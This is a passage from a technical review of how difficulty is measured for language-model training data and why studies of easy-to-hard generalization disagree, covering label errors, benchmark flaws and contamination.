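*Prediction depth* measures difficulty by network layer instead of training epoch. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the answer from the activations. An item's prediction depth is the earliest layer where the classifier's prediction matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. Easy items tend to have a low prediction depth. An item the network gets wrong can also have a low prediction depth, because the classifier's prediction is compared with the network's own answer.

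### What happened when models trained on each region

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 common-sense questions with two options each. They tested it on other WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an independent set of similar questions.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
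|---|---|---|
| All items | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third (easy to learn) | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Lowest-confidence third (hard to learn) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Highest-variability third (ambiguous) | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |

Training on easy items gave the worst results on both tests. Hase and colleagues contrast their own results with these, but the two studies disagree less than it seems. An untrained classifier would get about 50% of the WinoGrande questions right. Measured from that baseline, training on the easiest third gives (69.4 − 50) / (77.9 − 50), or about 70%, of the gain from training on the hardest third. Hase and colleagues usually found an SGR between 70% and 100%. The comparison is approximate because Swayamdipta and colleagues didn't limit the test to hard items.

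The models also needed some easy items to learn anything. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, accuracy stayed at chance, even after several restarts. Training on a random sample of the same size worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous items with easy ones also worked, and the resulting model scored higher on WinoGrande than the one trained on the random sample. If training on hard examples failed in a similar way, an SGR estimate would be invalid, because the hard-trained model would no longer be a ceiling. This is less likely with current language models, which can already do much of the task before fine-tuning.

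### Using these measures on current language models

Data maps suit classifiers that train for several epochs on thousands of labeled items. They are harder to apply to current language models, which often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt and answer in free text. PVI has a similar problem, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list open-ended text as future work. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts PVI by replacing fine-tuning with examples in the prompt.

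Recent work with training dynamics still uses small models. For their 2026 study, Toborek and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which all date from 2018 or 2019, on SNLI. Features such as sentence length gave so little information about learning difficulty in that study that a researcher couldn't have used them instead of training a model to find the ambiguous items.

Description length adapts more easily to language models. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it for fine-tuning, where it is the sum of the model's losses on each batch just before it trains on that batch. A researcher can read this from the log of the first epoch and doesn't have to train separate models. They then subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

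excess description length = description length − number of labels × test loss of the final model

If encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,200 bits during training and the final model encodes each new label in 0.4 bits, the excess is 1,200 − (1,000 × 0.4) = 800 bits. This excess measures how much the model learned that also applies to new items. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity, the area under the learning curve that lies above the final loss.

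The excess could help explain why training on easy items works. Hase and colleagues suspect that easy examples bring out skills a model already has. Donoway and colleagues argue that bringing out an existing skill should look different from learning a new one. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can show which kind of answer the user wants. The code length of later labels then drops quickly. A new skill may have many separate parts, and the model has to see examples of each. With 100 equally common parts, that takes about 519 random examples on average, and the information gained per example can rise before it falls. These predictions come from toy models, and Donoway and colleagues leave the experiments to a companion paper. A researcher could test the predictions by comparing the excess for easy and hard training sets.

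### Wrong labels look like difficulty

The main weakness of all these measures is that an item with a wrong label looks hard. Suppose the answer key is wrong for the question in the earlier table of training sizes, and the model divides its remaining probability equally among the three wrong options. The option in the key then gets probabilities of 0.25, 0.23, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.07. The description length rises from 5.6 bits to 13.9, and it keeps growing with training because the model becomes surer of the right answer. An easier question with a wrong key would look even harder for the same reason.

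Real datasets contain such items. One of the ten SNLI pairs with the lowest PVI has a first sentence that describes a woman laughing and a second that states she is not laughing. The dataset labels the second sentence as following from the first. BERT gave this label a probability of roughly 0.1%, which produced a PVI of −7.9 bits. "Cynthia chewed." is among the hardest CoLA items. The dataset labels it ungrammatical, although Ethayarajh and colleagues think it may be fine.

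Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items, all of them easy to learn, and training the model again. Confidence fell on the changed items, and a simple classifier could separate them from unchanged items by confidence alone. When they applied this classifier to the original dataset and checked some of the items it flagged, most were mislabelled or ambiguous.

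Confidence can therefore help researchers find labelling errors, but it can't confirm them. A correctly labelled question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same low probabilities as an easy question labelled with the wrong answer, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell them apart. Deleting the items with the most extreme scores automatically would also remove some hard but correctly labelled questions, so researchers should check these items by hand.

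Excess description length can help show whether a hard dataset contains something to learn. If 1,000 four-option questions have random labels, encoding the labels during training takes 2,000 bits, and encoding each new label with the final model still takes 2 bits. The excess is zero because the model has learned nothing that applies to new items. A clearly positive excess is therefore evidence that the dataset contains something to learn. An excess near zero is harder to interpret, since the labels could be random or the task could need more data. The measure also fails to detect consistent labeling errors. If annotators always mislabel one kind of sentence in the same way, a model can learn their rule, and those items will look easy.

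## How far the measures agree and whether the choice changes the result

If two measures put nearly the same questions in the hard group, researchers can use whichever is easier to obtain. When the measures disagree, two studies of the same dataset may reach different conclusions about easy-to-hard generalization because they use different definitions of "hard".

### How closely the measures agree

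Hase and colleagues calculated the rank correlations between the measures available for each of their datasets and describe them as fairly low. Yet the accuracy of Llama-2-70b fell as difficulty rose on nearly every measure. Two measures can both be related to accuracy while correlating only weakly with each other. For example, if school grade and question length each correlate at 0.3 with how hard a question is for the model, and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In a dataset of several thousand questions, a correlation of 0.3 is still enough for average accuracy to fall visibly from one difficulty level to the next.

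The size of that fall varies a lot. The table shows how Llama-2-70b did on the easy and hard items of each dataset when its prompt contained only easy examples.

| Dataset and measure | Easy items | Hard items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 93.7% | 89.7% | 4.0 points |
| MMLU, high school or college | 58.0% | 53.5% | 4.5 points |
| ARC, expert rating | 93.9% | 88.2% | 5.7 points |
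| ARC, Bloom level | 94.7% | 85.9% | 8.8 points |
| StrategyQA, number of facts | 75.5% | 66.2% | 9.3 points |
| GSM8K, number of steps | 68.3% | 23.7% | 44.6 points |

For this model, eighth-grade science is barely harder than science from grades 3 to 5, while long word problems are much harder than short ones. So good results on the hard ARC questions are less surprising than good results on the hard GSM8K problems would be.

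Answer length on MMLU was the exception to the pattern. Without examples, Llama-2-70b answered 59.7% of the questions with long answers correctly, compared with about 51% of all questions, so the "hard" group was easier than average. This may be because many mathematics questions have a short number as their answer, while easier questions in other subjects have a phrase.

Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with difficulties estimated by item response theory (IRT) from the results of thousands of language models. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table shows the strongest undisputed correlations and some of those that had the opposite sign to the one expected.

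| Dataset | Human measure | ρ with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number of steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH, level 5 only | Number of steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

The paper contradicts itself about answer length in MATH. Its main text gives a correlation of 0.56, the highest in the study, but an appendix caption describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. The correlation shouldn't count as evidence either way until someone recalculates it from the team's published data.

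The results for reasoning steps also differ sharply between the two mathematics datasets. This could be because GSM8K solutions put each step on its own line, while MATH solutions mix prose and equations, so it is less clear what counts as a step.

Sentence length also correlated weakly with IRT difficulty in older work. *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) compared the two on six language datasets. The highest correlation was 0.21, for judging whether a film review is positive, and the lowest was −0.19, for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other four were between −0.09 and 0.03.

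Two measures can agree closely for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a language model wrote 378 questions for data science courses and gave each one a difficulty label and a Bloom level. The two correlated at 0.90, which the paper attributes to the model's labelling habits, since the model had produced them together. The questions labelled harder also had longer wording, longer answer options and more digits.

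Such labels can be unrelated to how well students do. *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) describes a classroom system in which a language model wrote 6,648 questions and labeled each as basic, moderate or advanced. On the 730 questions with at least five scored attempts, the correlation between these labels and the share of correct answers was −0.01. Solve rates based on as few as five attempts are imprecise, which would weaken a real correlation but probably not erase it. The result could also be misleading if the system gave the advanced questions mainly to stronger students, since their success would make those questions look easier.

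### Do people and models find different things hard?

Kordi and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. In one of their examples, a third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question falls in the hardest tenth of ARC by IRT difficulty, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Another example, an eighth-grade question about how a dam affects a river, falls in the easiest tenth.

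A 70-billion-parameter model has very likely learned that the ball speeds up. The leaderboard's software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model generates no reasoning first, so some failures may come from the test format.

Other examples show the limits of the human labels. One MMLU-Pro question asks how many people a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1,536.64, which one has to round up, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. The question counts as easy because it is filed under a high-school subject, but many adults would get it wrong too.

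The human measures in the comparison are grades, ratings, lengths and step counts, which may be poor guides to what people find hard. None of them records whether people answered correctly. Suppose a grade label correlates at 0.4 with people's failure rates, and those failure rates correlate at 0.7 with models' failure rates. If the label has no other connection to model difficulty, its correlation with models' failure rates will be only 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, even though people and models largely agree.

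The choice of questions can weaken the correlations further, because a correlation is usually lower when it is calculated on a narrow range of difficulty, an effect called range restriction. All 1,324 MATH problems in the study are level 5, the hardest level. The ARC questions appear to come only from its Challenge set, which leaves out questions that simple programs could answer. BBH is a selection of tasks on which language models did particularly poorly.

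To see why, imagine comparing height with basketball ability among all adults and then only among people between 1.95 and 2.00 metres tall. Height still matters in the second group, but everyone has about the same amount of it, so the remaining differences in ability come mostly from other things. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrow sample is:

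restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the spread of the measure in the sample divided by its spread over the full range. The table shows the formula's results for a full-range correlation of 0.7.

| Spread of the sample compared with the full range | Correlation in the sample |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.44 |
| Three tenths | 0.28 |
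| One fifth | 0.19 |

The formula can't correct Kordi and colleagues' figures because it applies only to samples selected on the measure itself, and the MATH problems were selected by level and then compared by number of steps. Such indirect selection usually weakens a correlation less than direct selection does. Nobody knows how much higher the correlations would be on all five levels of MATH or on the whole of ARC.

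Evidence from a much wider range supports the same conclusion, though. On METR's tasks, which take people from a second to 30 hours, Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time correlated at about 0.9 with difficulty estimated from model results. By the formula above, a sample with a quarter of that spread would show a correlation of about 0.46. The human measure may also partly explain the contrast with the study by Kordi and colleagues, since METR mostly timed people doing the tasks, while a grade label involves no human attempts.

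Range restriction of this kind brings a correlation closer to zero but doesn't reverse its sign, so it can't explain why longer answers are associated with easier questions in MMLU-Pro. Nor can it explain the gap between 0.49 and 1 in GSM8K, where Kordi and colleagues used the whole test set. The weak correlations are good evidence that grades and lengths are poor predictors of which questions a model will fail, but much weaker evidence that different questions are hard for people and for models. Testing that claim requires success rates for both on the same wide range of items. Laverghetta and colleagues had such data in a small study, and found close agreement on some kinds of question and almost none on others.

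### Two training experiments

Training experiments have also produced conflicting results. Hase and colleagues found that easy data is nearly as good as hard data for performance on hard questions, but Kordi and colleagues found that training on easy questions often fails to help with hard ones.

Hase and colleagues mostly put a few solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b. They ran each experiment with five random selections of training items and calculated the intervals by resampling both the selections and the test questions.

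With examples in the prompt, SGR on ARC was 0.98 ± 0.36 for expert ratings and 1.00 ± 0.20 for Bloom levels, similar to the 0.96 for grades. On GSM8K it was 0.79 ± 0.60. The intervals for MMLU and StrategyQA are about as wide or wider, so the headline range of 70% to 100% covers only the point estimates, and the data are also consistent with values outside it. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.079 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, but the published version gives 0.016 for MMLU, so only the StrategyQA result is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

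SGR can also be high when training on easy problems works noticeably less well than training on hard ones. On the hard GSM8K problems, the easy-trained model solved 23.7% and the hard-trained model solved 28.2%, about a fifth more. SGR was still 0.79 because the zero-shot model solved so few.

The team repeated the MMLU experiment with smaller versions of Llama-2. They describe SGR as close to 100% at every size, but for the 13-billion-parameter model the three accuracies were 38.0%, 39.2% and 39.6%. These give an SGR of 75%, based on a gap of only 1.6 points between the lowest and highest accuracies.

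They then kept the college questions as the test and made the training questions easier:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on college questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0% |
| Grade 3 | 51.3% | 57% |
| Grade 8 | 52.2% | 74% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% |

SGR falls steadily as the examples get easier, but the difference between third-grade and college examples is only 2.3 points, or about 14 of the 603 questions. The grade 3 and grade 8 examples come from ARC instead of MMLU, so the rows differ in source as well as difficulty.

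Kordi and colleagues started with seven instruction-tuned models, four from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). They divided each dataset into ten equal groups by IRT difficulty, fine-tuned all of a model's weights on one group for five passes, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group and subtracted the model's zero-shot accuracy from each result.

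The gains were largest when the training and test groups were close in difficulty, and they shrank as the groups grew further apart. In some cases fine-tuning left a model worse than it had been before. The details varied by dataset:

- On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but quickly got worse from the middle of the scale upwards.
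- On BBH, training on the hardest groups lowered the same model's accuracy on easy questions.
- On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate generalization, but the Llama models showed none for most groups.
- On ARC, fine-tuning changed almost nothing, whichever group the model trained on.

The groups are small, so individual results are noisy. A tenth of GSM8K is about 132 problems. If fine-tuning changes the outcome on 15% of them, with as many gains as losses, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Kordi and colleagues used one random seed and reported no confidence intervals. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison because it appears across model sizes and in both model families.

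Both studies found that training on easy problems helps less as the gap in difficulty grows, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge this. The studies differ on how fast the benefit disappears.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalization because those studies used human measures, divided their data into only two or three groups, and tested a narrower set of skills. But other parts of the design changed too.

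| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Mostly human labels and counts | IRT difficulty from language models |
| Groups | Easy and hard, usually with a medium group left out | Ten equal groups |
| Main starting model | Llama-2-70b, without instruction training | Qwen2.5 14B, with instruction training |
| Training | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 items for probes and added weights | All weights, on about 76 to 1,203 items |
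| Score | Share of the gap between zero-shot and hard-trained accuracy | Points gained or lost against zero-shot accuracy |

Differences in the starting model and the score are enough to make similar behaviour look like opposite results. A model without instruction training often does badly zero-shot because it fails to identify the task from the prompt. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight examples. Easy examples can recover much of such a gap just by showing the model how to respond. An instruction-trained model already responds properly, so easy examples have less to improve.

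An instruction-trained model might score 80% on hard questions zero-shot and still score 80% after training on either easy or hard questions. By the method of Kordi and colleagues, easy training has failed to generalize, because the gain is zero. SGR is undefined, because it is 0/0. The correct conclusion is that neither kind of training taught the model anything. The near-zero gains on ARC could have the same explanation.

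Kordi and colleagues can't rule this out, since their study has no ceiling for any group. A model trained on the hardest tenth has already seen the answers to that group's questions, so they excluded results where the training and test groups were the same. To compare how well easy and hard training prepare a model for the hardest tenth, they would have had to train one model on half of that tenth and test on the other half. Training on the second-hardest tenth is the nearest substitute in their data.

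Fine-tuning can also harm a model for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did significantly worse than before. They therefore replaced these solutions with ones written by Qwen and Llama models wherever sampling produced a correct one. The hardest training groups probably kept more of the harmful original solutions, because models solve the hardest problems least often.

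The results of Hase and colleagues show that the training method can change the outcome even when the difficulty measure stays the same. On hard StrategyQA questions, Llama-2-70b did slightly better with hard examples than with easy ones (68.3% against 66.2%) when it wrote out its reasoning. When it answered directly, it did better with easy examples (67.5% against 61.0%), and hard examples barely improved on the zero-shot accuracy of 60.9%. On GSM8K, SGR was about 0.8 with examples in the prompt and 0.5 with fine-tuning.

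The number of groups determines how far apart "easy" and "hard" are. If difficulty is normally distributed, the means of the easiest and hardest tenths are 3.5 standard deviations apart. For the easiest and hardest 30%, which Hase and colleagues used for lengths and model-based scores, the gap is 2.3 standard deviations.

An imperfect measure shrinks this distance further. If a human label correlates at only 0.2 with difficulty for models, splitting at 30% and 70% separates the groups by about 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 standard deviations on the model scale. That is less than a seventh of the distance between the extreme tenths in the study by Kordi and colleagues. A model could therefore generalize well across the small gap and poorly across the large one.

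### Other studies on easy and hard training data

The results of other experiments don't follow a clear pattern by difficulty measure either. The table includes three that Kordi and colleagues summarise: one by Yang and colleagues (2024), *Easy2Hard-Bench* by Ding and colleagues, and *Hard Examples Are All You Need* by Pikus and colleagues. "Fine-tuning" here means training on worked answers, not reinforcement learning.

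| Study | Source of difficulty | Training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People and models | Prompt examples, probes, fine-tuning | Easy data is nearly as good as hard data on hard questions |
| Yang and colleagues | People | Prompt examples, fine-tuning | Hard data does more than easy data to make a model consistent on easier problems |
| Ding and colleagues | People and models | Fine-tuning | Results are best when training and test difficulty match |
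| Pikus and colleagues | Models | Reinforcement learning | The hardest data gives the best results |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models | Fine-tuning | Neither easy nor hard data generalizes consistently |

Human measures of difficulty don't explain why some studies favour easy data and others hard data, since Yang and colleagues used human measures and found an advantage for hard data. The training method doesn't explain it either. Pikus and colleagues favour hard data for reinforcement learning, while Sun and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and got good results by rewarding the model with an evaluator trained on easy problems.

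The studies also had different aims. Yang and colleagues examined whether a model that can solve a hard problem also solves a related easier one, while Hase and colleagues mainly studied whether accuracy improves on hard problems. Hard training data could be best for making a model reliable on easy problems and still be no better than easy data for improving its accuracy on hard ones.

### Changing only the measure

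Hase and colleagues come closest to a controlled test in their paper's appendix, where they split ARC by eight difficulty measures and kept the model, the number of prompt examples and the scoring the same. Three of the eight are versions of their model-based measure, which depends on the probability that smaller models give to the correct answer. All accuracies below are on hard questions, as defined by the measure in each row. For the last five rows, SGR is calculated from the published accuracies.

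| Measure | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom level | 85.9% | 85.9% | 1.00 |
| Expert rating | 88.2% | 88.3% | 0.98 |
| School grade | 89.7% | 89.9% | 0.96 |
| Smaller models, with added weights trained | 77.1% | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| Smaller models, zero-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | 0.81 |
| Smaller models, with probes | 78.1% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| Answer length | 89.9% | 91.7% | 0.71 |
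| Question length | 87.3% | 89.6% | 0.67 |

Training on hard questions had almost no advantage when grades, ratings or Bloom levels defined difficulty, but an advantage of about two points under the other five measures. So the choice of measure seems to affect the result. However, the paper gives intervals only for the first three rows, and some of the differences in SGR could be due to chance.

The effect is much too small to explain the disagreement between the two studies by itself. The model-based splits do select questions that are harder for Llama-2-70b, whose zero-shot accuracy on them was only 66% to 72%, but easy examples still recovered about 80% of the gap. If switching from human to model-based difficulty were enough to make easy-to-hard generalization fail, SGR should have dropped much further. The choice of measure might still matter more with ten difficulty groups, where the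 extremes are further apart, or for models trained differently.

In the two length rows, hard examples may have an advantage because a prompt full of long answers resembles a test set full of long answers. That similarity could help even if long questions are no harder than short ones.

On the other two datasets with alternative splits, SGR varied more. On MMLU it was 0.72 for answer length, 0.69 for question length and 1.16 for the zero-shot score from smaller models. On StrategyQA it was 0.43 for question length. Hase and colleagues describe SGR as high across all these measures, but both question-length figures are below 70%, the bottom of their headline range.

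One StrategyQA result shows how a difficulty measure can create a misleading split. When smaller models' zero-shot predictions defined difficulty, Llama-2-70b scored 26.9% on the hard questions without examples, far below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. With hard examples it scored 83.6%, above its average of about 74% on the whole dataset, even though a model shouldn't do better on hard questions than on ordinary ones.

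A likely explanation is that the smaller models tended to give one answer, such as "yes". The questions they did worst on would then mostly have the answer "no". A prompt of these questions would teach the larger model to answer "no", which is correct for most of the hard test questions. The SGR of 0.70 on this split may therefore reflect the balance of answers more than difficulty. A researcher could check this by choosing equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions for each group.

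Settling the disagreement would take an experiment that keeps the questions, model and training method the same and changes only the difficulty labels. ARC would suit this because its questions have school grades and many already have IRT difficulties. A researcher could split the questions into equal easy and hard groups, once by grade and once by IRT difficulty, hold out some hard questions from each split, and test every trained model on both held-out sets. If easy-trained models did about as well as hard-trained ones on the grade-based test but much worse on the IRT-based one, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement. Repeating the experiment with prompt examples and with full fine-tuning, on models with and without instruction training, would show how much of the disagreement comes from those choices.

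## What else differs between easy and hard sets

Splitting questions by difficulty usually splits them by other properties too. Hard questions are often longer, cover different subjects and have more mistakes in their answer keys. If a model trained on easy questions does worse on hard ones, any of these differences could be the cause.

SGR partly controls for differences other than difficulty, because it compares the zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained models on the same hard test questions. But it doesn't control for differences between the training sets. Hard training questions usually resemble the hard test questions in length, subject and style as well as difficulty, which gives the hard-trained model an advantage unrelated to difficulty.

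### Length

Models can fail problems that need long solutions simply because a token limit cuts them off before they give an answer. Hase and colleagues allowed 100 tokens on StrategyQA and 300 on GSM8K, after checking that these limits didn't lower accuracy on the hard questions. Kordi and colleagues report a limit of 256 tokens. A correct solution to a level 5 MATH problem can easily be longer, so if the limit applied to MATH, some of the failures there were due to length.

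Scoring can also penalise long answers. On multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Unless the scoring corrects for length, a long correct answer is at a disadvantage against short wrong ones.

In StrategyQA, a split by the number of characters in the answer would put all the "no" questions in the easy set and all the "yes" questions in the hard set, so Hase and colleagues left it out. Suppose they had used it, and the zero-shot model got half of the hard questions right. A model trained only on "no" answers might answer "no" every time and get every hard question wrong, while one trained only on "yes" answers might get them all right. SGR would then be (0 − 50) / (100 − 50), or −100%, although neither model had learned anything about trivia.

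Researchers can check for a length effect by choosing easy training examples that are as long as the hard ones. If accuracy on the hard test questions rises, differences in length caused part of the gap that seemed to come from difficulty.

### Topic

Easy and hard sets split by education level also differ in the topics they cover. A college physics course covers quantum mechanics, for example, and a high-school course usually doesn't. The mix of subjects can differ too. Suppose a model gets 90% of biology questions and 60% of physics questions right at both the high-school and college levels. If the easy set is 70% biology and 30% physics, and the hard set is the reverse, accuracy falls from 81% to 69%, even though difficulty has no effect within either subject.

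The widest jump in difficulty in the study by Hase and colleagues, from eighth-grade to college questions, also involves a change in subjects. Llama-2-70b scored 1.3 points lower on the college questions with eighth-grade examples in its prompt than with high-school ones. But the high-school examples came from the same five subjects as the test, including mathematics and computer science, while the eighth-grade examples were all school science. Some of the drop could come from the missing subjects. Scoring the models only on college biology, chemistry and physics would show how much, and would require no new training.

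### Format

Examples also show a model what kind of answer to give, which the zero-shot model has to infer without them. If easy and hard examples help equally with this, they add the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the SGR, which pushes a low SGR towards 100%.

Hase and colleagues tried prompts made of trivial questions, which serve as a format-only control for this. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions, such as which of cheese, apples, carrots or bread is usually yellow, and 40 yes/no questions, such as whether cheese comes from a plant. They put ten of these questions in each MMLU prompt and eight in each StrategyQA prompt, then had Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B answer hard questions without writing out their reasoning. They averaged the results over five prompts.

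All the sets of examples had the right format, but in three of four comparisons the best set was significantly better than the others, so format alone couldn't explain the results.

The control doesn't show how much of SGR comes from format, though. To find out, one could use the accuracy with trivial examples as the floor instead of zero-shot accuracy. The table recalculates the earlier SGR values for the college questions, supposing that trivial examples had raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%. (The second figure is invented for illustration.)

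| Examples in the prompt | SGR with the zero-shot floor | SGR with the format-only floor |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 57% | 26% |
| High school | 98% | 97% |

The result for high-school examples would survive, while the result for third-grade examples would lose more than half its value.

The control has two other limits. The trivial questions come with correct answers, which makes them a form of very easy supervision, so good results with them wouldn't prove that only format mattered. A stricter control would keep the real training questions and shuffle their answers. Hase and colleagues also ran the control only on MMLU and StrategyQA. It would have been more useful on GSM8K, because the zero-shot prompt for that dataset used a different template and the model solved very few problems.

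### Wrong answer keys

If a split is based on models' failures, mislabelled questions tend to end up in the hard set, because a wrong label makes a question look hard.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a striking example. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed a software issue. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, which were the ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

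- 49 had tests that required one particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different function name fails.
- 26 had tests for functionality that the description left out. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.
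- 7 had other flaws.

A researcher who used o3's pass rate to define difficulty would have put these 82 problems in the hard set. Their flaws remained after a screening in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems in the dataset, so the audit shows only that at least 16% of the problems in the dataset are flawed.

Bad tests can also make a problem look too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, which human reviewers named as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, but only roughly 70% are sound, so they must be passing some of the broken ones.

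When people assign the difficulty levels, flawed questions aren't necessarily concentrated in the hardest levels. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and its changelog gives the numbers by tier.

| | Problems before the update | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
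| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Errors weren't more common in Tier 4, the hardest tier, although reviewers may have missed more of them in its research-level mathematics. The Tier 4 errors seem to have been harder to fix, since Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems in that tier and under 2% of the others.

In contrast to these audits, Kordi and colleagues found only five wrong answers in the hardest tenth of GSM8K. But questions can also be badly written. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 GSM8K questions and found one with a wrong answer and 26 that were badly written. Together these make up 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the figure for GSM8K as 5%. In one of the badly written questions, a farmer has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

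At a rate of 9%, the full GSM8K test set would contain about 119 flawed questions. About 12 of them would be in the hardest tenth by chance, and more if models tend to fail them. Wrong answers alone are much rarer. A rate of one in 300 suggests about four in the whole test set, fewer than the five in the hardest tenth. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single question, but it is consistent with wrong answers being more common among the questions models fail. Even so, 12 flawed questions out of 132 wouldn't explain why the group as a whole is hard.

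Harder material isn't always worse labelled. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in 10% of the questions they checked from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, but in less than 1% of those from MMLU's high-school mathematics subset. Researchers need to check both sets before concluding that the hard one has more errors.

### How wrong labels can make easy training look better

Suppose a study uses yes/no questions, and training on correct labels raises accuracy on the hard test questions from 60% to 70%, whether the training questions are easy or hard. SGR should then be 100%.

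Now suppose 20% of the hard training labels are wrong, all the easy ones are right, and each wrong label cancels the effect of one correct label. Out of 100 hard labels, the 20 wrong ones cancel 20 of the 80 correct ones, which leaves the effect of 60. The hard-trained model therefore gains 6 points instead of 10 and reaches 66%. SGR is 10/6, or 167%, which makes easy training look much better than hard training.

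The hard test questions may have the same error rate as the hard training questions. A model is then marked correct when it and the answer key are both right or both wrong. With a 20% error rate in the key, a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

| Model | True accuracy | Score with 20% of the test key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60% | 56% |
| Easy-trained | 70% | 62% |
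| Hard-trained, 20% wrong labels | 66% | 59.6% |
| SGR | 167% | 167% |

Random errors in the test key don't change SGR, because they shrink all the differences by the same factor. They make it less precise, since the denominator falls from 6 points to 3.6. Systematic errors can make hard training look better than it is. If annotators share a misconception, the hard-trained model can learn it from the training labels and be marked correct for repeating it on the test.

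An SGR above 100% would at least make a researcher suspicious. It is more dangerous when the difficulty gap hurts performance and label errors hide the effect. If easy training reached only 66%, the true SGR would be 6/10, or 60%, but the errors in the hard labels would raise the measured SGR to 100%.

A developer who just wants to know which data to buy doesn't need to separate the effect of label errors from the effect of difficulty. Label errors are a drawback of hard data, and Hase and colleagues were right to include them when they compared easy and hard data as purchases. But to test whether models generalize from easy problems to hard ones, researchers have to remove the effect of label errors.

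### Contamination

A model can also answer a hard question because the question and its answer were in its pretraining data, which is called *contamination*. If a model remembers a hard question, its success isn't evidence of how it would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for, so passing tests like these is better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. In a separate test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes from memory.

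Contamination can also make training look more effective than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined reports that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME problems even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models seldom showed the same gains. The paper attributed the difference to contamination of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. If random rewards can raise scores on these problems, training on easy examples could also raise them without any generalization from easy to hard.

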